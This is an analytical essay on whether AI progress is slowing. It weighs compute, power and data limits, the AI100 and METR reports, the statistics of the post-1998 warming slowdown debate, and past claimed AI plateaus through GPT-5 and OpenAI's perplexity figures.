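One possible cause of a real slowdown in AI is the end of a shift in how companies divide their compute. Reinforcement learning began as a small share of training compute, so it could grow faster than the total for a while. If it grows tenfold a year while the total grows 3.3-fold, its share would rise from 1% to half in about three and a half years, or from 10% to half in about 17 months. After that, it can hardly grow faster than the total. If this shift has been the main source of the speed-up, progress should then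 slow down. Outsiders could roughly predict when if they knew the shares, but companies mostly keep them private.

Money and electricity were already harder to get in 2026. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) reports that long-term US interest rates rose to levels last seen in 2002, and that a shortage of power for new data centres made expansion slower and more expensive. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in early November. There was still demand for computing capacity. Nicholas Mersch, an analyst at Purpose Investments, told Investing News Network in March that this boom differed from the dot-com bubble because customers were using the capacity that companies built.

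A shortage of power looks more like the silicon shortage than like the limit on clock speeds. High prices give people a reason to build power plants, which open after some years. If power became the main constraint, progress would probably slow for a few years and possibly catch up somewhat afterwards. The limit on spending is harder to overcome, because building more factories would not make it affordable to spend a third of the world's output on computing.

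### Data and the AI100 report

On 10 November 2026, a panel of 12 experts chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford published the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that assesses the field every five years. According to Constantin's summary, the report attributes the main advances of the past five years to scaling (more compute and more data) and finds that this approach is running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the best models costs too much.

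In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of usable public text, and that AI companies would use it all up sometime between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing as they had. The 2024 reports of disappointing gains from bigger pretraining runs are consistent with companies running short of data, though they may have had other causes.

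Running out of text doesn't have to stop progress, because companies can also train models on the models' own attempts at a problem. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of software. A lack of data would then slow down other kinds of work first, and the slowdown could be absent from a chart built on checkable tasks. This partly resembles speech recognition in the 2000s, when further work on one method brought little improvement, but here the successor, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, is already in wide use.

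*AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the AI100 panel's conclusions, including that limits on data and compute are "shifting the frontier" towards reasoning and towards more computation while a model is answering. The panel also calls the pace since 2021 unprecedented, and expects the next five years to be just as surprising if that pace continues. The headline about scaling reaching its limits is therefore stronger than the panel's conclusion, which concerns one way of making progress and doesn't claim that AI has stopped improving. Similarly, when clock speeds stopped rising, one way of making computers faster ended.

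The report is weak evidence about timing. It appears every five years, so it is slow to include new results, and Constantin notes that the panel itself warns readers will find it out of date. The panel also points out that AI's effect on the economy does not yet show up in national statistics or company returns. If that continues, investors may stop paying for growth in compute before any physical limit applies.

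### METR's finding on bottlenecks

Five days before the AI100 report, METR published a contrary finding. Its staff saw no evidence at Anthropic of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, Infobae reports. METR also said that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its view of these obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

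METR's staff had seen inside information that the AI100 panel lacked, but readers can't examine their reasoning because Anthropic removed the analysis of the individual bottlenecks from the public version of their report, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

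The two reports conflict less than their headlines suggest. Companies order chips and start building data centres well before they train a model on them, so the compute for most of the next year's models already exists or is under construction. A shortage of money or power in late 2026 would mostly affect models from 2028 onwards. METR's finding covers one company over 12 months, so it doesn't rule out the longer-term limits that the panel describes.

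METR's report does weaken the argument from inputs in one respect. In that argument, compute, money and data come from outside and get scarcer. But according to Infobae, METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic comes from using AI in the research. Taken literally, if the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI contributes about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without it would be about 1.2 times the old one. If slower growth in compute then halved that 1.2 while AI still contributed 0.72, progress would still be about 1.3 times as fast as before October 2025.

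AI's contribution might shrink, though, because most research ideas need experiments, which need chips. Once AI produces ideas faster than the company can test them, more help with ideas adds little, and the limit on compute matters again. METR looked for such a bottleneck and didn't find one for the coming year, but a company with more ideas than it has the chips to test could reach it soon after.

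## How long a flat stretch must last: the dispute over slower warming after 1998

When global surface temperature seemed to level off after 1998, climate scientists disagreed about whether anything had happened at all. Clock speeds and solar prices, by contrast, had clearly gone flat, and the only question was how long that would last. Much of the dispute over temperature is about how many years of data it takes to show that a trend has changed. This may be the most closely studied plateau in any science, and Risbey (2018) puts the number of articles about it at more than 200.

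### The figures from 2013

In September 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, reported that the surface had warmed by 0.05°C a decade from 1998 to 2012, compared with 0.12°C a decade from 1951 to 2012. Opponents of climate policy had claimed since at least 2006 that warming stopped in 1998, and many took the new figures as an official admission. Many climate scientists also wrote of a "hiatus", and Britain's Met Office had titled three reports that July *The recent pause in global warming*. Scientists had good reason to investigate, because greenhouse gases were still accumulating and 111 of the 114 model simulations that the IPCC examined showed faster surface warming over those 15 years than was observed.

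The IPCC estimated that the surface warmed by 0.05°C a decade from 1998 to 2012, with a range of −0.05 to 0.15°C. That range includes both zero and 0.12°C, the rate for 1951 to 2012, so 15 years of data were not enough to show either that the surface had warmed or that warming had slowed.

### How many years a trend needs

Suppose that yearly temperatures scatter independently around a straight line with standard deviation σ. The standard error of the fitted slope is then

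SE = σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where the sum adds up each year's squared distance from the middle year, t̄. For n consecutive years the sum is n(n² − 1)/12, which is close to n³/12, so

SE ≈ σ√12 / n^1.5

Extra years make the estimated slope more precise because they add points, and because those points fall at the ends of the record, where they influence the slope most. Doubling the length of a record therefore cuts the error in the slope by a factor of 2.8.

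A trend of b degrees a year is two standard errors away from zero when

n = (2√12 × σ / b)^(2/3)

With warming of 0.018°C a year and yearly noise of 0.1°C, which are illustrative but realistic values, the trend takes about 11 years to detect if the noise in each year is independent. But the ocean stores heat, so a warm year tends to follow another warm one. If this correlation raises the standard error by a factor of √2, detecting the trend takes about 14 years.

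Even then, an analyst has only a 50% chance of detecting the trend. When the true trend equals two standard errors, noise pushes the fitted slope below the threshold as often as above it. The table shows how the requirement grows for harder questions. The chance of success is about 50% in every row except the second.

| What the analyst wants to show | Independent years | Correlated years |
| --- | --- | --- |
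| Warming of 0.018°C a year differs from zero | 11 | 14 |
| The same, with a 90% chance of success | 16 | 20 |
| Warming has halved, if the earlier rate is known exactly | 18 | 23 |
| Warming has halved, if the earlier rate comes from 29 years of data | 20 | 28 |

The argument in 2013 was about 15 years of data, roughly enough for the first row and too few for the rest.

### Mistakes in reading the slow years

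The year 1998 was the hottest on record at the time, largely because of an unusually strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years. In a 15-year fit starting in 1998, the first year lies 7 years from the middle, and the squared distances of all 15 years from the middle add up to 280. Each extra 0.1°C in 1998 therefore lowers the slope by 0.1 × 7/280 = 0.0025°C a year, or 0.025°C a decade. An extra 0.2°C lowers it by 0.05°C a decade, as much as the trend the IPCC reported. The IPCC noted that the trend depends on the starting year, and gave 15-year trends of 0.13, 0.14 and 0.07°C a decade for periods starting in 1995, 1996 and 1997.

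Choosing a slow period after seeing the data also distorts the usual significance test, just as choosing the longest gap between records does. *Global temperature evolution* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill, 2017) calculates the size of this distortion. In HadCRUT4, a British temperature record, the surface warmed by 0.172°C a decade from 1972 to 2000, with yearly noise of 0.103°C, and by only 0.030°C a decade from 2001 to 2014. For a 14-year period picked in advance, the standard error is 0.068°C a decade, so the later trend is about two standard errors below the earlier one, which would have less than a 2% chance of happening if the underlying trend hadn't changed.

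But there were 30 14-year periods to choose from between 1972 and 2014. Rahmstorf and colleagues simulated 10,000 histories in which the old trend and noise continued, and 31% of them contained at least one 14-year period with warming as slow as in the real one. The figure was 73% for GISTEMP, a NASA record in which the trend for 2001 to 2014 was 0.074°C a decade. For 2000 to 2012 in the same record it was 96%, so the absence of such a slow period would have been more surprising. All these percentages are probably too low, because the simulations used independent noise and treated the length of the period as fixed, although people had also chosen the length after seeing the data.

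A third mistake was to fit two separate lines that did not meet. The later line can start well above the end of the earlier one, and the jump between them hides part of the warming. Such a fit has two extra parameters, a new slope and a new starting level, but a simple comparison of slopes counts only the first, while the Chow test counts both. Rahmstorf and colleagues applied the Chow test to a break in 2001 and got a p-value (the chance of a difference this large if nothing had changed) of 0.06 for HadCRUT4 and 0.30 for the record kept by the US agency NOAA, before correcting for the choice of date. When they required the lines to meet, none of the five records they tested gave even 80% confidence that the trend had changed.

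People also confused "no significant warming" with "no warming". In February 2010 the BBC asked Phil Jones, a climatologist at the University of East Anglia, whether there had been statistically significant warming since 1995. He replied that the trend for 1995 to 2009 was 0.12°C a decade and fell just short of significance. That estimate was close to the long-term rate, but the *Mail on Sunday* reported his answer as an admission that there had been no global warming since 1995. A year later, Jones told the BBC that adding the data for 2010 had made the trend significant.

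### Letting the data choose the date

Change-point analysis avoids some of these problems by estimating the dates of any changes from the data. Cahill, Rahmstorf and Parnell (2015), in *Change points of global temperature*, fitted four temperature records with straight segments that had to meet. With a single change point at time γ, the model is

temperature = α + β₁ × (t − γ) before γ, and α + β₂ × (t − γ) after it

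where α is the temperature at the change point and β₁ and β₂ are the two slopes. They required the segments to meet for a physical reason. A change in the factors that heat the planet can alter the rate of warming at once, but the ocean holds too much heat for the temperature itself to jump.

Cahill and colleagues compared models with different numbers of change points, using a criterion that rewards a close fit but penalises extra parameters. The best-scoring model had three, at about 1912, 1940 and 1970. When they added a fourth, the fit did not converge on a date for it.

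The same analysis did find an earlier plateau, which lasted 30 years, twice as long as the disputed one. Between about 1940 and 1970, the HadCRUT4 temperature changed by only −0.03 ± 0.04°C a decade, because cooling from aerosols (fine airborne particles, here mostly from industrial pollution) nearly cancelled the warming from greenhouse gases. It then rose by 0.17 ± 0.03°C a decade.

Finding no change in a trend is good evidence against one only if the method would probably have detected a real change. To test this, Cahill and colleagues replaced the GISTEMP temperatures from 1998 to 2014 with simulated ones that had no trend, and repeated this 100 times. Their analysis found a change point after 1998 in 92% of cases. It would probably have detected a complete halt in warming, so its failure to find a change in the real temperatures is strong evidence against a pause.

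Failure to detect a change is much weaker evidence against a slowdown than against a complete halt. With the illustrative values above and independent years, a two-standard-error test would detect a halving of the warming rate that lasts 17 years only about 43% of the time, even if the analyst knows the old rate and the date of the change. The same calculation for a complete halt gives 95%, close to what Cahill and colleagues found. Warming could therefore have slowed by half in 1998 and quite easily gone undetected in 2014.

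Rahmstorf and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2015 and 2016 included, both record years in most data sets. They again found no change after 1980 in any of five records, but acknowledged that noise might hide smaller changes.

### Corrections to the thermometer record

Some of the apparent slowdown came from the measurements. The HadCRUT4 temperature record covered about 84% of the Earth's surface and left the rest out of its average, which in effect assumed that the gaps warmed like everywhere else. The largest gaps were near the poles, and the Arctic had been warming two to three times as fast as the globe. In 2014 Kevin Cowtan and Robert Way filled the gaps with estimates from nearby stations and satellite data, which raised the estimated trend for 1997 to 2012 from about 0.05 to 0.12°C a decade.

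In 2015 Thomas Karl and colleagues at NOAA corrected a bias in the sea temperature data. Many ships measure seawater after drawing it into the engine room, and their readings averaged about 0.12°C warmer than those of nearby buoys. As buoys supplied a growing share of the data, the average drifted down even where the sea did not cool. Karl's team added 0.12°C to the buoy readings and made several smaller changes. These changes raised NOAA's trend for 1998 to 2012 from 0.04 to 0.09°C a decade. The trend for 2000 to 2014 was 0.116°C a decade, slightly above the 0.113°C for 1950 to 1999, and the team concluded there had been no slowdown. IEAGHG's *Has Global Warming Slowed Over The Last Decade or Not* (2017) notes that a study published in January 2017 supported their analysis.

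The two corrections applied to different data sets, so their effects can't simply be added together. Karl's correction removed about a third of the shortfall from the warming rate since 1970, which was about 0.17°C a decade. Cowtan and Way's removed about three-fifths. The remaining shortfall was 0.05 to 0.08°C a decade, which is between one and one and a half standard errors for a trend over a period of this length, even if the years are independent.

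### The case for a real slowdown

In *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown* (2016), Fyfe, Meehl and nine other climate scientists objected that their colleagues had gone too far in dismissing the slowdown. They agreed that warming had not stopped, but argued that it really had slowed for a while and that the causes were known.

They first objected to Karl's baseline of 1950 to 1999. It includes two decades of the earlier plateau, when greenhouse gases were rising more slowly and aerosol pollution was growing fast, so its average warming rate is low and easy to match. They preferred 1972 to 2001, when human influence on the climate rose fairly steadily. Karl's corrected rate of 0.116°C a decade is about a third below the rate for that period, roughly 0.17°C a decade.

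This is a fair criticism of Karl's conclusion. But Fyfe and colleagues also called the warming from 2001 to 2014 "significantly smaller" than the baseline rate, and Rahmstorf and colleagues replied that Fyfe's group had given no statistical analysis to support this. The simulations that gave 31% and 73% covered exactly that period.

The physical evidence is stronger. In 2013 Yu Kosaka and Shang-Ping Xie ran a climate model with surface temperatures in the central and eastern tropical Pacific, about 8% of the globe, set to match observations. The model calculated the rest. Its global temperature followed the real one closely from 1970 to 2012, including the years of slower warming, with a correlation of 0.97. When they let the model calculate the Pacific too, it kept warming after 2000. This contrast between the two runs is better evidence than the correlation, which comes partly from the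 long-term warming that both series share.

The mechanism is fairly well understood. When the trade winds strengthen, they push warm surface water westwards and colder water rises in the east. This can persist for a decade or more and then reverse, in a pattern called the Interdecadal Pacific Oscillation. The timing of the oscillation varies across an ordinary set of model runs, so it largely disappears from their average. Fyfe and colleagues report that it matched the real Pacific by chance in 10 of 262 runs, and that those 10 also showed the slow warming. Satellite measurements, which cover nearly the whole globe, also show slower warming in the lower atmosphere, so gaps in Arctic data can't be the whole explanation.

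Kosaka and Xie supplied the Pacific's temperatures to their model, so their result doesn't explain why the Pacific cooled. McSweeney (2016), in *Aerosol emissions key to the surface warming ‘slowdown’, study says*, describes research that attributed a central role in the slowdown to aerosol emissions. If this pollution helped cool the Pacific, human activity, rather than natural variability, caused part of the slowdown.

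If the swing was natural, the two sides largely agree about the climate. Cahill and Rahmstorf wanted to know whether the long-run trend had changed, and treated everything else as noise. Fyfe and colleagues were explaining part of that noise. Noise in this sense can have a cause, such as a temporary cooling of the Pacific, which can flatten a temperature chart for years without changing the underlying trend.

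Knowing the cause also helped with forecasting. Fyfe and colleagues thought a "surge" in temperature was possible once the Pacific reversed, and noted forecasts that it would soon do so. Most temperature records reached new highs in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A straight-line fit could only have predicted a return towards the line at some unknown date.

### Has warming sped up?

Temperatures in 2023 were far above the trend, and some researchers argued that warming had accelerated. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, ran change-point tests on four temperature records that ended in 2023 and found no change in the warming rate after the 1970s.

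They also calculated how large an acceleration would have to be to be detectable. In the current version of HadCRUT, starting in 1970, the biggest difference in slope came from placing the change in 2012, with warming of 0.19°C a decade before and 0.29°C after. For the difference to be statistically significant, the later rate would have had to reach 0.39°C, more than double the earlier one. A change of about 35% around 2010, whether warming sped up or slowed down, would not become detectable until about 2035. A test that finds no acceleration in 2023 is therefore little evidence against a moderate one, as the earlier tests were little evidence against a moderate slowdown.

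Beaulieu and colleagues also showed how a careless analysis could mistakenly find an acceleration in warming. When they treated the years as independent and allowed jumps between successive trend lines, the program detected an acceleration in 2012. The errors left over from that fit were strongly correlated, which contradicts the assumption of independence and invalidates the result.

Reducing the noise is one way to detect a change sooner. By the formula above, halving σ shortens the record needed by 37%. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (March 2026), Foster and Rahmstorf estimated the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and variations in sunlight and subtracted them from five temperature records. In the unadjusted data, the evidence for acceleration fell short of 95% confidence even with 2024 included. In the adjusted data, a curved trend fitted better than a straight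 one with more than 98% confidence, and a change-point test found an acceleration in 2013 or 2014 with more than 99% confidence.

Their analysis avoids the mistakes people made about the slower warming after 1998. The trend segments meet, the test allows for correlated noise, and simulations account for the freedom to choose the date when the trend changes. When the two hottest years, 2023 and 2024, are left out, the result still reaches 95% confidence in the NASA and NOAA records, but not in the other three.

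The size of the acceleration is less certain. The change-point fit puts current warming at 0.34 to 0.42°C a decade, while the curved fit puts it at 0.25 to 0.29°C. For most of the records, the standard error of either rate is only about 0.03 or 0.04°C, so the shape of the fitted line affects the estimate more than the noise does. Zeke Hausfather, quoted in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study* (Tandon, 2026), called removing El Niño "more of an art than a science" and doubted that the rate was as high as 0.35°C. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, found the methods generally sound but objected that the tests treat the adjusted temperatures as exact, although the adjustment is uncertain. Accounting for that uncertainty would lower the confidence in their results by an unknown amount.

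Repeated testing is another problem, since climate scientists have checked for a change many times as new data came in. In *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, Vera-Valdés (2026) tested for a gradually rising rate of warming in 432 overlapping periods, all starting in 1970 and ending in successive months from 1990 to 2025. A single test on the full record, adjusted for El Niño and the sun, finds significant acceleration in all five data sets. After correction for repeated testing, the acceleration remains significant in three. Assuming that the rate rises ever more slowly, it first becomes significant in those three in periods ending between mid-2023 and mid-2024. The same test without the correction would have found it six to seven and a half years earlier. Without the adjustment for El Niño and the sun, the corrected tests find no significant acceleration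 in any data set.

The correction is strict for a reader who runs the test only once, in 2026, but it suits scientists who would have announced acceleration in any month when the test came out positive. Vera-Valdés also proves that a change-point test will eventually find a break in a trend that curves smoothly, so the date of 2013 or 2014 doesn't necessarily mark any event.

Tandon reports that Fyfe's co-author Michael Mann told CNN there was no evidence that warming had accelerated over the past ten years and attributed the recent heat spikes to El Niño. Beaulieu praised the new analysis but warned that the acceleration "may prove temporary".

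Other evidence supports an acceleration. The ocean has been gaining heat faster since 2020, and the gap between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it emits has widened. Scientists had also expected some acceleration based on climate models. Lenssen found that the average simulated warming rate rose from 0.18°C a decade in 2000 to 2012 to 0.30°C a decade in 2013 to 2025, though individual runs varied so much that the two sets overlap.

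Hausfather thinks the most likely cause of the faster warming is a fall in sulphur dioxide pollution, which had been masking part of the warming from greenhouse gases. If he is right, the rate should fall back towards what greenhouse gases alone produce once little sulphur is left to remove, although the extra warming will remain.

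## Three supposed plateaus in AI progress, 2023 to 2025

People who declared that AI progress had stalled usually relied on a few months of results, and sometimes on only one disappointing model, whereas climate scientists had argued about 15 years of temperature data. These claims were most common in the year after GPT-4 came out, in late 2024 when larger training runs reportedly brought smaller gains, and in August 2025 after the release of GPT-5.

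### GPT-4's year in front

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and no model beat its score on the ECI for 352 days. No later leader has lasted even a third as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The first models to beat GPT-4 did so by small margins. The frontier rose from 125.8 in March 2023 to 130.0 in June 2024, or about 3 points a year, compared with 14 to 15 a year since.

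Bill Gates told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* in October 2023 that there were reasons to think GPT technology had reached a plateau, but said he might be wrong. In April 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argued that returns were diminishing. He pointed out that several companies had caught up with GPT-4 and none had gone far beyond it.

In October 2023, seven months into the flat stretch, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about when machines would outperform people at every task. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The researchers were probably still adjusting their views to ChatGPT and GPT-4, and a few months without a new record did little to offset the effect of those releases.

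One reason for the flat stretch is that GPT-4 was a very large improvement. METR estimates a time horizon of 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 and about 5 minutes for GPT-4, a year later. That is three doublings, when the long-run trend gives fewer than two a year. The line that Epoch AI fitted to later ECI records suggests a similar jump. Extended back at 14 points a year, it passes through about 117 in March 2023, 9 points below GPT-4, and doesn't reach GPT-4's score until November. The jump could therefore account for about eight months of the plateau, but not the rest, because by June 2024 the frontier was 4 points below the line.

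This calculation assumes that the later pace also held before 2024. If the normal pace was nearer 8 points a year, GPT-4 was on the trend line when it came out, and the whole period was a lull. Too few models from those years have enough scores to show which account is right, though METR's figures are more consistent with GPT-4 being a jump above the trend.

METR's chart was also much less flat than the ECI in the same period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record holder in June 2024, had a time horizon of 18 minutes, nearly two doublings above GPT-4. The long-run trend would have given a little over two doublings. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis suggests that some of that growth may have been an effect of the scale.

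Plotting models by the end of their training instead of their release date makes the flat stretch longer. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released three months after its training ended, the frontier gained 4.2 points in about 19 months, or 2.7 a year. Using training dates also moves the steep rise before the plateau from 2023 back to 2022, when the public still had only GPT-3.5. OpenAI kept refining GPT-4 until its release, though, so some of its score comes from work done in those seven months. Delayed release therefore can't explain this plateau, unless OpenAI was also withholding a better model in 2023.

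The flat stretch after GPT-4's release was probably not a pause in the underlying trend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Its competitors were still catching up, and OpenAI spent much of the following year making its models cheaper. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens at launch, while GPT-4o, which scored 3 points higher, cost $5 in May 2024.

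In September 2024, o1-mini raised the record by 6.6 points, bringing the frontier back to within about a point of Epoch AI's line. The best explanation for most of the plateau is an unusually large step, which counts as chance. The first half of 2024 looks more like a short but real lull at the frontier, while the leading company was working on other things.

### The pretraining reports of late 2024

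Companies build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. In post-training, they train it further to make it useful, for instance by reinforcement learning. Most of the gains from GPT-2 to GPT-4 came from larger pretraining runs.

On 9 November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI staff had tested the company's next large model, code-named Orion, and found that it improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Two days later Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start a rival company, thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic that week. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to the reports with a short post saying there was no wall. In December Sutskever told a conference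 that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there was only one internet to train on.

Sutskever's claim was about one way of improving models, and he was looking for others. Many commentators turned it into a claim that AI progress was running out. Public evidence already contradicted that broader claim. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models two months before the reports, and one of them, o1-mini, held the ECI record. Five weeks after the reports, the full version of o1 raised the record from 136.6 to 142.7. OpenAI previewed o3 three days later, and the record rose another 12 points over the following year.

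The narrower claim held up better for a while. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it never held the ECI record. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on the model, reports that it cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 10 times as much per output token, and calls it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". In OpenAI's launch figures for a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 9%, GPT-4.5 scored 37%, and o3-mini, a small and cheap reasoning model, scored 87%.

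That result doesn't break a scaling law. These laws predict the error a model makes in guessing text, usually called its loss, and they have always implied diminishing returns:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A and α are constants. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated α at about 0.05. At that value, ten times as much compute removes only about 11% of the loss above E, so the law predicts a modest gain from a run that large. The company still has to decide whether that gain is worth the money, and in 2025 reasoning training gave much more improvement for the money.

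*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* argues that larger runs are worthwhile because reinforcement learning works much better on models with more pretraining. A reader commented on the post that this is hard to settle from public scores, because post-training had also improved and nobody could tell what pretraining contributed without access to the base models, meaning the models before post-training.

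### What OpenAI's base models show

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the missing figures. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, and proposes that AI companies use the measure to agree on limits to development. OpenAI tests each model on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. For a text of N tokens,

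log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, as is usual, these correspond to giving the right token an average probability of 37% and 40% (a geometric mean).

The figures support Sutskever's claim more strongly than most people expected. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the release, finds little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. It names GPT-4.5 as the exception, at a similar level to GPT-5.5 from spring 2026. So the large run apparently produced a better base model, and OpenAI's main product line took about a year to match it.

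Over roughly the same period, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 Pro, the ECI frontier rose 29 points. Anyone who saw only the perplexity chart in December 2025 would have concluded that AI had barely improved since 2023. The chart didn't show the improvement because, as OpenAI acknowledges, reasoning before answering greatly improves what a model can do but doesn't lower its perplexity.

According to the commentary, the plateau in pretraining ended with GPT-5.3 in February 2026. Recent base models score below 0.8, and OpenAI says that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. OpenAI calls the change a "steep acceleration in 2026" and credits it mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to help from AI itself. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is nearly twice the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and almost all of it happened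 within a year.

Some of the flat stretch may be an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and according to the commentary the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token covers more text, and a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. A later model that scored 0.91 would then have made more than half as much progress over GPT-4 as GPT-4 made over GPT-3.5. The commentary also reports that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI scaling, worries that the chart's whole shape comes from the measurement. OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small. But the tokenizer changed long before 2026, so it probably didn't cause that year's drop.

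The series is hard to extrapolate because the value of E is unknown. OpenAI expects further new abilities when models reach 0.68 to 0.70. The table shows the share of removable loss that each step eliminates under three assumptions about the floor.

| Assumed floor | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (0.99 to 0.91) | GPT-4 to the mathematics model (0.91 to 0.76) | Next step (0.76 to 0.69) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
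| 0 | 8% | 16% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 48% | 44% |

The next step is about as large as the one that led to GPT-4 if the floor is zero, and twice as large if the floor is 0.6, though it would look slightly smaller on the chart. As models approach the floor, the line will flatten however fast they improve, just as test scores flatten near the maximum.

Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says that scores from different companies are not directly comparable. Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and got permission to use OpenAI's test data, so its scores may be an exception. Its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

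The narrow claim of 2024, about pretraining, was right for OpenAI for about a year after Sutskever made it, and probably for the year and a half before, so it described a pause. The broad claim, about AI progress as a whole, was wrong from the start because pretraining is only one input to that progress. Of the four explanations, a real slowdown fits pretraining, but the trend that most people cared about didn't slow.

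### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after people had spent more than two years imagining a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Altman compared it to an expert with a PhD in any subject. He admitted that on the first day, a fault in the software that chose between its fast and slow versions made it seem much less clever than it was. Marcus called the model overdue, overhyped and underwhelming, and *The New Yorker* asked whether AI might not get much better than this. A forecaster's newsletter post, *GPT-5*, was less hostile but still called the model a small step for intelligence, and said that o1 and o3 had been the recent models to shock people.

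METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, against 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, the previous leader. That is a gain of 49% in 113 days, or a doubling time of about 197 days, almost exactly the long-run rate. (The paper by Kwa and colleagues gives 1 hour 50 minutes for o3.) METR's interval for GPT-5 ran from about one hour to four and a half hours, so the estimate was also consistent with no gain or a near-tripling. The result was slightly below the 2 hours 45 minutes or so that traders on the prediction market Manifold had expected, but they had given a result this low roughly a one-in-three chance.

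Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from its name, which led people to expect a large advance. The ECI frontier rose by 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but GPT-5 added only the last 2.5 because o1, o3 and other models had already added the rest. If OpenAI had released nothing in between, the same model would have looked like a very large advance.

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* made this comparison at the time, pointing out that GPT-4 Turbo had solved 2.8% of SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 solved 65%. That overstates the improvement in the models, because GPT-4 Turbo got its 2.8% without agent scaffolding. With scaffolding, it scores 22.4% on the benchmark's leaderboard, so the fairer comparison is a threefold gain, not a 23-fold one. Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found dramatic gains in both, using benchmarks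 that were prominent in each period. People replace benchmarks once models master them, so prominent ones nearly always have room for a dramatic gain. The comparison is therefore good evidence against a halt, but we can learn little from it about whether the two steps were equally large.

In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, despite the higher version number. It reasoned that post-training had been a small part of total training compute, and that OpenAI could gain more from expanding it than from another large pretraining run. Expanding post-training on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments, so OpenAI used a smaller model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI could not keep expanding post-training alone.

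Nesov, a commenter on AI hardware, added a reason to do with serving the model to users. A large model runs cheaply only if it fits in the memory of one tightly linked group of chips. Most of the Nvidia systems then in use had 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes per group, while the newest had 14 to 20 but were scarce. He predicted that OpenAI would have to keep a smaller flagship until mid to late 2026. OpenAI's base models improved sharply that year, which fits both accounts, although perplexity doesn't indicate how large a model is.

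### Greenblatt's update and the next six months

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a revised forecast in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). It gives numbers for what he had expected, what he saw and what he expected next.

At the start of 2025, he thought it plausible that companies would make very fast progress by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, perhaps reaching a time horizon of eight hours by August. The time horizon actually doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than in 2024 (185 days) or historically (210 days). But no single model made a very large jump, and he thought o3 might have been a one-time gain followed by a return to roughly the old rate. Returns from pretraining also seemed weaker than before. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years.

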